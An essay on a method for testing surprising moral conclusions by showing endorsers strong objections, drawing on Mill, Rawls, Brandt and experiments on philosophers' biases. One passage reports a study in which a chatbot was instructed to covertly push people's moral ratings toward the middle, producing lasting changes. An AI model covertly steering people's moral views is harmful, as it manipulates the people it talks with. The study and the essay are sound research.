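# Testing Surprising Moral Conclusions by Showing Those Who Accept Them the Strongest Objections

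## The test and what it is for

Moral philosophers sometimes read an argument for a conclusion that few people hold, find nothing wrong with the argument, and accept the conclusion. One way to test that acceptance is to show them the best case against the conclusion and ask whether they still accept it. The original argument may come from a person or an AI system, and a separate AI model may write the case against the conclusion. The procedure is short, but its results are hard to interpret because people keep or drop beliefs for many reasons that have little to do with the quality of an argument.

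### The steps

A researcher takes each expert, usually an academic philosopher with training in judging moral arguments, through the same sequence:

1. Record the expert's prior view of the conclusion, before the expert has seen any argument.
2. Show the argument for the conclusion.
3. Record the *first endorsement*: does the expert now accept the conclusion? An expert who does is an *endorser*, and only endorsers go on.
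4. Show the endorser the strongest objections.
5. Record the *second endorsement*: does the endorser still accept the conclusion, and for what reasons?

If the endorser still accepts the conclusion at step 5, the result is a *survival*. If the endorser now rejects the conclusion or suspends judgment, the result is a *reversal*, even though moving from "yes" to "I don't know" is a milder change than the word suggests.

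Step 1 records what each expert believed before reading the argument. An expert who already believed the conclusion will probably accept it at step 3 whatever the argument is like, and without this record nobody could tell that expert from one who changed sides on reading the argument. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith imagines an AI system that can foresee how a human's answer to a question will differ depending on how it presents the question. A researcher can produce the same effect by accident, so it is safest to use the same words at steps 1, 3 and 5.

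Step 4 requires a *steelman*, an opposing case stated as strongly as its ablest defenders would state it. An *objecting model*, a second AI model, writes the objections to the first model's argument. A weak objection can ruin the test. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes a mock proof that one can derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Many readers will want to object that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this objection fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes. A better objection is to the premise that all her beliefs are true, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they should. Three expert raters gave the failed objection overall marks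 of 0 to 0.05 out of 1, and the better one 0.95 to 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the failed objection 0.9 for strength. An endorser who saw only the failed objection would be right to dismiss it, and the researcher would then record a survival for a bad argument.

Step 5 requires reasons because a bare yes or no can hide deference. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett distinguish people who find a language model's reasons convincing from people who simply defer to the model. In the first of their three studies, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but advice from language models persuaded them just as much. The dilemmas were everyday ones, and philosophers may defer less. Still, if an endorser writes "the second AI seemed to know the literature" instead of naming the premise that failed, that suggests deference.

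### A running example

An invented example of a surprising moral conclusion is "Forgetting a promise can wrong someone more than deliberately breaking it." The argument for it, also invented, has two premises.

- **Premise 1:** The wrong lies in giving the other person's claim too little weight.
- **Premise 2:** The deliberate breaker gives that claim some weight. The forgetter gives it none.

Suppose Ruth has promised to drive a neighbour to a hospital appointment. In one version, she remembers, thinks about how much the neighbour is counting on her, and goes to a concert anyway. In another, the promise never crosses her mind. Suppose also that the neighbour's claim deserves a weight of 10. Ruth gives it 4 when she remembers, falling short by 6, and 0 when she forgets, falling short by 10. If the wrong is the shortfall, as Premise 1 implies, then forgetting is the greater wrong here. The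 conclusion is only that forgetting *can* be worse, so one pair of cases like this is enough to establish it.

Most people would probably say the opposite, since "I forgot" usually works as an excuse. But the example is useful because each premise sounds reasonable by itself. A philosopher who accepts the conclusion may have learned something about why being forgotten hurts, or may have missed a shift in the meaning of "weight".

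A *rebutting* objection to an argument like this gives reason to think the conclusion false, for instance that contempt for a claim one plainly sees is always the worse wrong. An *undercutting* objection shows that the argument does not support the conclusion, for instance because never thinking of a claim differs from giving it zero weight. Even if an undercutting objection succeeds, the conclusion might still be true on some other ground. An endorser with no such ground should suspend judgment, so suspending judgment must count as a reversal.

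### One endorsement, two explanations

Suppose ten out of forty philosophers accept the conclusion about promises. They may have had an insight that the other thirty missed, or they may have been persuaded by a well-made but wrong argument. We can't tell which from their initial endorsement alone.

There is good reason to take the less flattering explanation seriously, particularly when a language model wrote the argument. In the experiment behind *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral an event was on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers instructed a chatbot to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, without telling people that it was doing so. People's moral views changed, and the changes lasted. The chatbot's side depended only on the person's starting rating, not on which side had the better case. Lazar, in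 *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, is on the whole impressed by current models' moral reasoning, but he grants that they can easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem.

Practice in arguing also doesn't seem to improve judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) had a small language model compete in a tournament of moral arguments that it also judged, and rewarded it for argument quality. The model's verdicts became more decisive and depended less on the order of the material. But it became less accurate about the allegorical meaning of fables and more willing to accept the framing of people's questions. The model had only four billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems, but it shows that a developer can train a model for good-sounding moral argument without improving its moral judgment.

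The reader is also a weak point in the exchange. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who sees a "huge cognitive difference" between nodding along to a text and producing one. He is describing authors who approve a model's draft as their own, but an endorser at step 3 is in much the same position, having agreed to reasoning that someone or something else put together. Strong objections make it harder to nod along, because the endorser has to decide which of two well-written cases is better.

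Step 4 rests on the hope that good arguments keep more of their endorsers than bad ones do (why they should is a separate philosophical question). How strongly an argument's survival supports it depends on how often bad arguments also survive. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the argument is sound by its probability if the argument is unsound. "Sound" is used loosely here to mean that the argument has true premises that support its conclusion. When the ratio is 1, the result is no evidence either way.

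Bad arguments could often survive the test. In *belief perseverance*, people keep a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited, so an endorser might concede every objection about Ruth and still believe the conclusion. *Inoculation* makes a belief resistant to later objections by exposing its holder to weakened or already answered ones. An argument that includes a few weak objections with answers may inoculate its reader at step 2, before the real test begins.

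Researchers have two checks against this. A *planted-flaw argument* contains an error that researchers added deliberately to see how often bad arguments survive the test. A *re-ask control* is a group of endorsers who answer the same question twice with no objection in between. Some of them will change their answer anyway, so researchers cannot attribute that share of the reversals to the objections.

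### Why the question arises for AI

Philosophers had this problem long before language models, but these models have changed the supply of arguments. Max Noichl estimates in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the estimate depends on the detection software and the threshold for false positives. Some of that assistance may only be polishing, but Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that peer-reviewed journals have published AI-written articles.

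A model that offers a surprising moral conclusion may be repeating a view that some philosopher defended decades ago, recombining pieces of several views, or going beyond anything in its training text. According to *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), the weights of every contemporary language model encode a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature, which gives reason to suspect repetition in every case. The same paper reports that a Google search could not find many of the more striking phrases its models had produced, but this is weak evidence of new ideas, since a model can express an existing idea in new words.

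In a 2026 *Nature* paper on how to test models' moral competence, Haas and colleagues treat the "facsimile problem" as a basic obstacle. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this problem as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the remedy they propose includes questions that the models have not seen before, because models have already absorbed the existing moral tests and the commentary on them.

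Sophisticated wording does not settle the question. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared models' moral explanations with the stages through which human moral reasoning develops. The explanations clustered at the highest stages regardless of model size, while most human adults reason at lower stages. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. Lazar's group found more favourable evidence in tests where models were better than humans, including philosophers, at identifying the morally relevant features of short written cases.

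An endorser can judge the argument about promises without knowing how the model arrived at it. Where the conclusion came from matters more at step 4. If the model has repeated an old view, philosophers have probably already published objections that a researcher can collect. If the conclusion is new, somebody has to write the objections from scratch, and nobody can be sure that the best one is among them.

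Ethics also lacks an answer key. Cooper and colleagues call a question "conceptual" if people can make progress on it by debating arguments but have no accessible true answer to check against and no widely accepted method for resolving it. Ethics is one of their main examples. Carlsmith observes that forecasters can at least score their shorter-range predictions, whereas ethics never gets that kind of empirical feedback. Researchers can find out where philosophers agree, but this doesn't establish that the philosophers are right.

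Software can check part of an argument. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that develops philosophical arguments, examines objections to them and uses the proof checker Lean on those it has formalized. If the promise argument were formalized, Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. But the dispute would be over whether the wrong of a broken promise lies in the weight one gives to a claim, which Lean could not settle.

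Researchers have mostly responded by grading reasoning instead of verdicts. In *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), philosophers wrote detailed criteria for analysing each moral case, and the best models met roughly 60 to 70% of them by weight. Lazar doubted that anyone could interpret such a score without a human baseline. His group asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had, and the models' scores rose as high as 89%.

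The test relies on a similar assumption, that experts can judge an argument more reliably than a bare conclusion. Cooper and colleagues defend a version of it, noting that both sides of unsettled debates often agree on which arguments are important. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, adds that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they could write, so experts might be able to assess an AI argument that none of them would have found. But he also points out that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian may be equally good philosophers, in which case skill at judging arguments would not bring them to the same conclusion.

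### No full trial yet

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole sequence with moral experts. The evidence comes from studies of its parts: psychologists' experiments on resistance to persuasion and belief perseverance, and a few recent AI studies that each cover one or two steps.

The closest AI protocol comes from *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026). They gave nine models 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas. A judge model matched each answer to a standard pattern of argument, such as argument from analogy, and posed the critical questions for that pattern to the model that had given the answer. Two judge models then scored the replies on whether the premises were acceptable and relevant, and whether together they gave enough reason for the conclusion. The models' replies scored well above the minimum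 score, and most of their failures were in giving enough reason for the conclusion.

That test measures whether an argument's author can defend it. No expert judges, before and after seeing the objections, whether to accept the verdict. By design, a utilitarian and a believer in strict duties could both score well while disagreeing about what to do, so a high score doesn't show which of them is right.

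*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) comes closer to this test with human participants. They rated on a six-point scale whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five, read aloud a counterargument written by ChatGPT, and then answered again. The researchers had prepared counterarguments for both sides, so every participant read one against their own view. But the participants were not moral experts, and the counterarguments challenged their own judgment about a familiar kind of dilemma rather than a surprising conclusion that an argument had persuaded them to accept.

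Cooper and colleagues supply expert judgments of objections. Their dataset holds 951 critiques of written positions, 478 of them by AI models, with 1,458 ratings from six people for qualities such as how central the attacked issue is and how well the attack succeeds. A researcher could use ratings like these to choose objections for step 4. The ratings do not cover whether a rater had accepted the position beforehand or gave it up after reading the critique.

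## Why surviving objections might be evidence

Philosophers have given at least three reasons to expect strong objections to drive more endorsers away from bad arguments than from good ones. Each reason concerns criticism of something different and supports a different claim about what survives, so a researcher who relies on the wrong one will overstate the result.

### Beliefs left open to attack

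The oldest of these arguments comes from the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a defence of free discussion. Mill observes that everyone admits to being fallible but few people take precautions against it. He thinks human judgment is still worth something because people can correct their errors. They need discussion as well as experience to do this, because someone has to argue about what the experience means. People earn trust in their own judgment by listening to everything others can say against it. The beliefs people have most warrant for therefore have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

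Mill wants beliefs to remain open to anyone's objections indefinitely. If every attempt to refute a belief fails, he says, "we are far enough from certainty still", but people have done the best that human reason currently allows and may act on the belief. For Mill, then, surviving objections justifies relying on a belief but doesn't establish that it is true. He hopes that if there is a better view, people who keep the question open may find it later. One of his own examples supports this caution. He says that people could not be so sure of Newtonian physics if nobody were allowed to question it. Newton's theory survived open questioning for more than two centuries, and then Einstein replaced it.

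In a separate argument, Mill says that anyone who has studied only one side of a question doesn't understand even that side well. Their reasons may be sound and unrefuted, but if they can't answer the opposing reasons, they have no basis for choosing between the two opinions and ought to suspend judgment. Mill exempts mathematics, where he thinks all the argument is on one side. In morals and politics, he says, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of dispelling the apparent support for its rivals.

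An endorser may accept, after reading two premises, that forgetting a promise can wrong someone more than deliberately breaking it, without having answered the obvious objection that "I forgot" is an excuse. By Mill's standard she should not be confident yet, even if she is right. If she then reads the objections and can explain how forgetting might reduce Ruth's blame without reducing the wrong to the neighbour, she is more justified in holding her belief. Whether the belief is also more likely to be true depends on Mill's argument about the open invitation, and a trial provides only a small part of what he asked for, because endorsers read just a handful of objections once.

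Mill also wanted people to hear objections from opponents who believe them and "defend them in earnest", because a teacher's summary rarely does them justice. If no such opponents exist, he says, people should imagine them and supply the strongest arguments a skilled devil's advocate could invent. A model that raises objections is presumably this kind of devil's advocate, which Mill would accept as a substitute.

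### Fit with everything else one believes

The American philosopher John Rawls applied criticism to a person's whole moral outlook. He named his method *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with considered moral judgments, which are those they make when well informed, calm and without a personal stake. They then look for principles that fit these judgments, and revise the principles or the judgments until the two agree.

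The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes narrow from wide versions of the method. Narrow equilibrium mostly tidies up the opinions a person already has. In wide equilibrium, the person must also weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology. Ideally, the person would consider every relevant philosophical argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do that and settled for comparing his theory with a few familiar rivals. A researcher who picks four or five objections for step 4 makes the same compromise.

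In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's previous entry on reflective equilibrium, Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide version, gives an example of a surprising moral conclusion. Many people begin by thinking that age, like race, is morally irrelevant, so that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages and nobody changes race, so a system that treats people differently at different ages throughout their lives need not leave anyone worse off than anyone else. Some people conclude that age rationing might sometimes be acceptable, which Daniels calls a "moral surprise". They could stop there in narrow equilibrium, but wide equilibrium would also require them to consider the moral theories that oppose the conclusion.

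Daniels says the method gives an account of justification, not truth. A person is justified in holding a principle that still fits the rest of their beliefs after this process, though a new argument can upset the equilibrium. Rawls was even more guarded, and in 1974 called the method "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. John Mikhail, in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, contrasts this partly psychological account with Daniels's deliberately non-psychological one. The difference probably matters for a trial. The second endorsement is roughly the right thing to record when the aim is to describe a person's moral outlook, but the person's reasons matter more than their answer in finding out whether that outlook is justified.

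Daniels added an *independence constraint*, which requires background theories to support a principle on some ground other than the judgments the principle already fits. Suppose the endorser defends Premise 1 by saying that all wrongs consist in giving people's claims too little weight, and her only reason for believing this is that it explains why forgetting a promise is so bad. Her theory then adds no support, because it rests only on the judgment it was meant to back up. If she believes it because it also makes sense of lying and negligence, it adds some. Michael DePaul, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks the constraint is superfluous, since anyone who invents theories to suit their judgments isn't following the method. He may be right, but a researcher can't assume that every endorser follows it properly, so it is worth asking at step 5 what the endorser's defence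 rests on.

### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt, a utilitarian critic of Rawls, proposed exposing desires to facts instead of starting from moral judgments. According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Brandt counts a desire, an act or a moral system as rational if it survives criticism by logic and the relevant available facts. The person has to bring these facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, a process Brandt called *cognitive psychotherapy*. He also required the reflection to be "value-free", so that nobody's prestige or moral vocabulary could influence the result.

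Someone bitten by a dog as a child might lose the urge to avoid dogs after dwelling on how few of them bite. By Brandt's definition, the urge was irrational if it disappears and rational if it remains. Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* quotes a line saying that a rational desire "can confront, or will even be produced by, awareness of the truth".

A desire that survives does not depend on ignorance or mistake, but that doesn't make it true, since desires are not true or false. To get from desires to morality, Brandt (1990), in *The science of man and wide reflective equilibrium*, asks what moral system we would want for our society if we were fully rational and expected to spend a lifetime in it. Survival could therefore show at most that fully informed people would want a moral code that includes the promise conclusion.

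Brandt's procedure would also change what goes into step 4. "Contempt for a claim one plainly sees is always the worse wrong" is a moral claim, so value-free reflection would exclude it. Brandt would instead show the endorser facts about how memory fails, how neighbours feel in each case, and perhaps where her own conviction came from. If she accepts the conclusion mainly because a parent once forgot to collect her from school, dwelling on that might weaken her conviction.

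He also distinguished objective rationality, which draws on all the relevant information, from subjective rationality, which draws on the beliefs that a person's own evidence supports. A trial can establish at most subjective rationality, because an endorser may respond sensibly to every objection she receives while a colleague knows a better one.

Two of Piper's objections in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* also apply to the test. She argues first that Brandt has found a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The therapy works by undoing old associations, and a person can lose an association without recognising any mistake. Similarly, an endorser might give up a conclusion because repeated attacks on it have worn her down. Piper also argues that people would choose Brandt's utilitarian society mainly because they were already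 benevolent, whatever the therapy did. The people who still accept the conclusion after a trial might likewise be those who arrived with a certain temperament. Step 1 would not detect this, because it records only their prior view of the conclusion, not the sympathies behind it.

### Errors that survive

Brandt's main objection to Rawls was that making beliefs coherent cannot justify them if none of them was credible to begin with. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme example from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in which a person judges that killing at random is morally required. If he is calm and well informed and has no personal stake in the matter, his judgment counts as "considered". With some ingenuity, he could then adjust his other beliefs to fit this judgment, and it would survive every objection he could understand.

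T. M. Scanlon replies that the justification comes from the process, not from the starting judgments. Someone who has worked through the main alternatives usually has a more credible view than someone who hasn't. Carl Knight compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism, who can follow laboratory procedure and still reach unreasonable findings that nobody would blame on the procedure.

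These replies show that reflection is typically better than no reflection, but they don't show how often the judgments that survive it are right. The comparison with science is also weaker than it looks, because other scientists can confront the creationist with observations and explain why their instruments are reliable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniels accepts that nobody has a comparable explanation of why moral judgments are reliable. He answers that it may be too early to demand one, and that we have no such causal explanation for mathematics and logic either. He also makes the same objection to Brandt, because the desires Brandt's method relies on come from the same upbringing and social pressures as moral judgments. That objection seems right, but it leaves both methods with the problem.

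A surprising conclusion makes the problem worse because anyone who accepts it has already let an argument override a first impression. DePaul allows this, even when the change is as drastic as a moral conversion. Catherine Elgin is more cautious and wants initially plausible commitments to keep a presumption in their favour, because beliefs may otherwise support one another only through "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations".

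Suppose our endorser answers one objection by denying that contempt is worse than carelessness, another by denying that good excuses reduce wrongs, and a third by denying that it matters what Ruth intended. The endorser still accepts the conclusion, but only by rejecting three other plausible beliefs. A researcher who records only "still accepts" will miss this, so it makes sense to ask endorsers what they gave up to keep the conclusion.

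Objections may also share the argument's assumptions and so leave them untested. Mill remarks in *On Liberty* that the same causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Objections collected only from London Churchmen would test the details of their creed but not its basic assumptions. Similarly, two philosophers who both think that a wrong lies in the wrongdoer's attitude could argue for hours about whether contempt is a worse attitude than inattention. Another might think that the wrong lies in leaving the neighbour without a lift, in which case Ruth wrongs him equally either way. If nobody with that view contributes an objection, the test will miss what may be the most serious difficulty for the conclusion.

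Defenders of reflective equilibrium respond by widening it further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of social disadvantage in which Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and their service providers, then revised their theory in response. Alice Baderin prefers to use the public's judgments about particular cases but not its theories, because she thinks philosophers' judgments are no longer independent of their principles. For the promise argument, this might mean asking people who have been let down what they minded most.

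Widening can also bring in evidence about bias. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders say a philosopher who knows this can correct for it, but the finding also gives some reason to doubt how well that would work.

Critics such as Peter Singer complain that a method that can accommodate every criticism is nearly empty. Scanlon largely agrees, but points out that under this method no one may exempt a favoured class of judgments from scrutiny or exclude a class in advance. A researcher can use this rule to choose objections, but not to decide when to stop collecting them.

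### Evidence of a moral fact, or what correctness consists in

How much this matters depends partly on what it means for a moral conclusion to be correct. A *moral realist* thinks the conclusion about promises is true or false whatever anyone would think of it after reflection. A *constructivist* thinks a correct conclusion is roughly one that people would endorse if they reasoned under the right conditions. Reflective equilibrium is compatible with both views. David Brink combines it with realism, while Rawls claimed only enough objectivity for his theory's "limited political purposes". Daniels leans tentatively towards realism, and in *Justice and Justification* (1996) he hopes that the wide method might resolve some traditional worries about objectivity in ethics.

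For the moral realist, surviving objections is at best evidence that a conclusion is true. It is evidence only if experts' reactions to objections depend somehow on whether the argument is good, and even a conclusion that survived forever could be false.

A constructivist can't treat every conclusion that survives objections as a success, because no serious constructivist theory counts an hour with five objections as "the right conditions." What an endorser accepts after that hour is only evidence of what she would accept after hearing everything relevant and thinking it through. The constructivist therefore needs good objections as much as the realist does. The realist thinks a conclusion could still be wrong in a way that no possible objection could reveal. The constructivist, at least in the simple version given here, disagrees because nothing would be left for the conclusion to be wrong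 about.

Realists and constructivists may also interpret a split result differently. Suppose one group of philosophers keeps the promise conclusion after hearing the objections and an equally careful group drops it. The realist infers that at least one group has made a mistake, though both may have been reasonable. A constructivist could agree, but could instead say that the right conditions do not settle the question, or that they settle it differently for people with different starting points.

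According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls seemed at first to expect that everyone might converge on one equilibrium. He later gave up this expectation because complexity, uncertainty and differences in experience lead people who reason freely to different moral outlooks. Scanlon advises finding where the two sides diverged, whether in their first judgments, in later revisions or in the principles they considered, and then asking which side chose better there. If neither did, the two views may be equally justified. A researcher would need the reasons collected at step 5 to make this comparison.

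G. A. Cohen's criticism of Rawls raises a further difficulty about reversals. Cohen argued that constructivists mix considerations of justice with other values and with facts about human behaviour, and so arrive at useful rules for regulating society rather than principles of justice. Suppose an endorser drops the promise conclusion because people can't help forgetting things, and life would be miserable if everyone treated forgetting as worse than betrayal. A constructivist might count that as a reason against the conclusion. On Cohen's view, it would be a reason against adopting a rule, and would leave open which act wrongs the neighbour more. Daniels replies that the criticism depends on Cohen's contested claim that principles of justice can't rest on facts at all. A researcher doesn't have to take sides, but should record such a reversal separately from one in which the endorser found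 a false premise.

### When survival carries weight

On either view, the objections must be good. They should include the best known attacks on each premise and at least one objection from someone who rejects the assumptions that the argument's supporters and usual critics share.

The endorser must also have understood the objections. Mill held that a person should feel "the whole force of the difficulty". A researcher can roughly test for this by asking her to restate the strongest objection in her own words, in a form its defenders would accept, before she answers it. If she can't, her continued acceptance of the conclusion isn't evidence for it, because she hasn't understood the objection.

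The hardest condition to check is that the objections would probably have changed this expert's mind if the argument had been bad. Some people would keep the conclusion whatever they read, perhaps because they are sure enough of it to dismiss contrary evidence in advance, a habit that Saul Kripke, Gilbert Harman and Thomas Kelly have all analysed. Their continued acceptance of the conclusion is no evidence for the argument, however good the objections were. Similarly, a reversal is little evidence against the argument if the expert gives in to any fluent criticism. In both cases the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

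No one can directly observe what an endorser would have done if the promise argument had been worse. The closest substitute is to give the same experts arguments of similar difficulty that contain planted flaws, show them objections of similar quality, and see how they respond.

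## Choosing the conclusions, the experts and the first measurement

Before anyone reads an objection, a researcher has to choose the conclusions, recruit the experts and record their first answers. Mistakes at this stage can make a conclusion survive or be reversed for reasons unrelated to the argument.

### Conclusions the experts don't already hold

How surprising a conclusion is depends on the audience. Many people would be surprised to hear that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of famine relief, but Peter Singer argued for this view in 1972, and some moral philosophers have agreed with him ever since.

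The record of prior views at step 1 should therefore let an expert answer that she accepts the conclusion, rejects it, has thought about it without deciding, or has never considered it. The researcher can then leave prior believers out of the main analysis and report the other groups separately. Separate reporting is useful because a philosopher who has argued in print that breaking a promise is always worse than forgetting it has to give up that view to endorse the opposite, while one who had never compared the two may be going along with the only argument she has read.

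Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, asked philosophers separately about their familiarity with a topic, their expertise on it, and whether they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment. These questions would work well here. For the trolley problem (a family of cases about killing one person to save several) and a related principle, 77% claimed familiarity, 40% a stable opinion and 20% expertise. Since many philosophers who were familiar with the topic did not report a stable opinion about it, a researcher should ask about both.

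Their questions came at the end of the session. Asking at the start is safer in a trial, because people who have just read a persuasive argument may misremember what they used to think. Mixing the conclusion in with a dozen unrelated moral claims makes it harder for experts to guess which one the trial is about.

It also helps to try out candidate conclusions on a separate panel. If half the panel already accepts a conclusion, it isn't surprising enough. If only one expert in ten accepts it after reading the argument, the researcher will need about 300 experts to find 30 who do.

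### Moral claims and disguised factual ones

Supporters and critics of the surprising conclusion "Boycotting sweatshops is usually wrong" may agree that it is wrong to make poor workers poorer, and disagree only about whether boycotts do that. If a supporter drops the conclusion after reading about wages in Bangladesh, she has changed her mind about economics. The researcher learns very little from this about how well moral arguments stand up to moral objections.

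A rough check is to imagine that everyone agrees on all the relevant non-moral facts. If the disagreement would then disappear, the claim is mostly factual. The researcher can drop it or write the facts into it ("If a boycott would cost these workers their only income, then...").

The conclusion about promises passes this check fairly well because the description of Ruth specifies most of the facts. But an endorser might assume that people who forget once will forget again, and think forgetting is worse for that reason, so the description should rule out that assumption.

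Loose wording can accidentally introduce a factual disagreement. In a well-known type of experiment, people choose between a programme that will save 200 of 800 people at risk and a gamble on saving everyone. David Mandel suggested that some readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". They would then disagree about the facts with readers who take the number as exact, so the two groups' different choices would not show a moral disagreement. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their own results, but a researcher can avoid the problem by writing "exactly 200".

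### Who counts as an expert

The test relies on the claim that experts can recognise better philosophy than they could write. In a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog supports this claim by arguing that it is easier to know that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at Parfit's level. His plan for improving AI philosophy depends on the same claim, because human philosophers would grade AI systems, the better systems would grade their successors, and so on.

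The claim is plausible, but he offers no data for it and concedes that the ability might fail at some level. His graders would also judge only competence, while endorsers have the harder task of deciding whether they agree with the answer. Plenty of philosophers admire Parfit's arguments but reject his conclusions, so a researcher should ask experts both how good they think an argument is and whether they accept its conclusion.

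Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) set out two requirements for treating philosophers' moral intuitions as expert. The intuitions must differ from those of ordinary people, and they must be less open to influences that have nothing to do with the truth. A doctorate doesn't guarantee either, and apparently neither does proven knowledge of a topic. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that the judgments of people with verifiable expertise in the free will debate still varied with how extraverted they were.

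For the promise argument, suitable experts would include people who have published on promising, blame or excuses. The researcher should check publications or set a short knowledge test instead of relying on what people say about their own expertise. But specialists are more likely to have a view already and to know the standard objections, so it makes sense to recruit some moral philosophers from outside the specialism too, and to avoid drawing the whole panel from one school of thought.

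The experts should not know whether a person or a model wrote the argument. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised answers and gave interviews about AI. In the interviews, they consistently denied that AI could have philosophical standing, but when they didn't know who had written a text, they credited AI answers with the kind of originality they associated with human philosophers. The sample was small, but hiding the author takes almost no effort.

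### How steady are philosophers' judgments?

The best evidence comes from experiments that test whether philosophers' answers change when something irrelevant is changed. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order of moral cases. In Switch, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In Push, the bystander shoves someone into the trolley's path to save the five. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 54% rated the two actions as morally equivalent, compared with 73% of those who saw Push first. The figures for academics in other fields were 55% and 71%, so training in philosophy made no visible difference.

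The order of the cases also affected whether the philosophers endorsed a general principle. The doctrine of double effect holds, roughly, that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect. Among the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Some philosophers apparently adopted a principle to fit the judgments they had just made.

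The 2015 study gave philosophers a better chance to resist the effect of the order in which they saw the cases. It compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected them just as much.

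Specialising in ethics didn't reduce the effect of order either. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the pair of trolley cases as equivalent when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among all other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that they are less affected by order.

Wording had an even larger effect. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the problem stated how many people would "die", compared with 32% when it described equivalent outcomes by how many would "be saved". Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

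The test asks about a general conclusion and not only about single cases, and the evidence on general principles is mixed. One result from 2015 is more encouraging for the test, since order had no detectable effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect (59% and 62%). But the choice of cases did affect their answers about another principle. Some participants saw Drop, in which the bystander uses a lever and a trapdoor, instead of Push. Of the philosophers who saw Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who saw Push.

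Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report a later preregistered experiment that tested five known biases in moral cases. Across all five cases, framing influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance. In a case about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards one fisherman, laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the one, while the philosophers' answers did not detectably depend on this. Horvath and Wiegmann count this as a real advantage for the philosophers, but concede that the effect on laypeople would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

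Some philosophers reply that quick answers to a questionnaire are not the careful judgments philosophy relies on. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested whether reflection changes people's answers. In five experiments with more than 1,800 people, they tried four ways of making participants think harder:

- making them wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering;
- promising double pay for the "right" answer;
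- warning them that they would have to explain their answer;
- giving them a mathematical puzzle first.

Only two of the 18 comparisons with people who got no such prompt showed any sign of an effect, and in both the extra thought moved people away from the view most philosophers hold. Participants who took longer of their own accord also answered much like the others.

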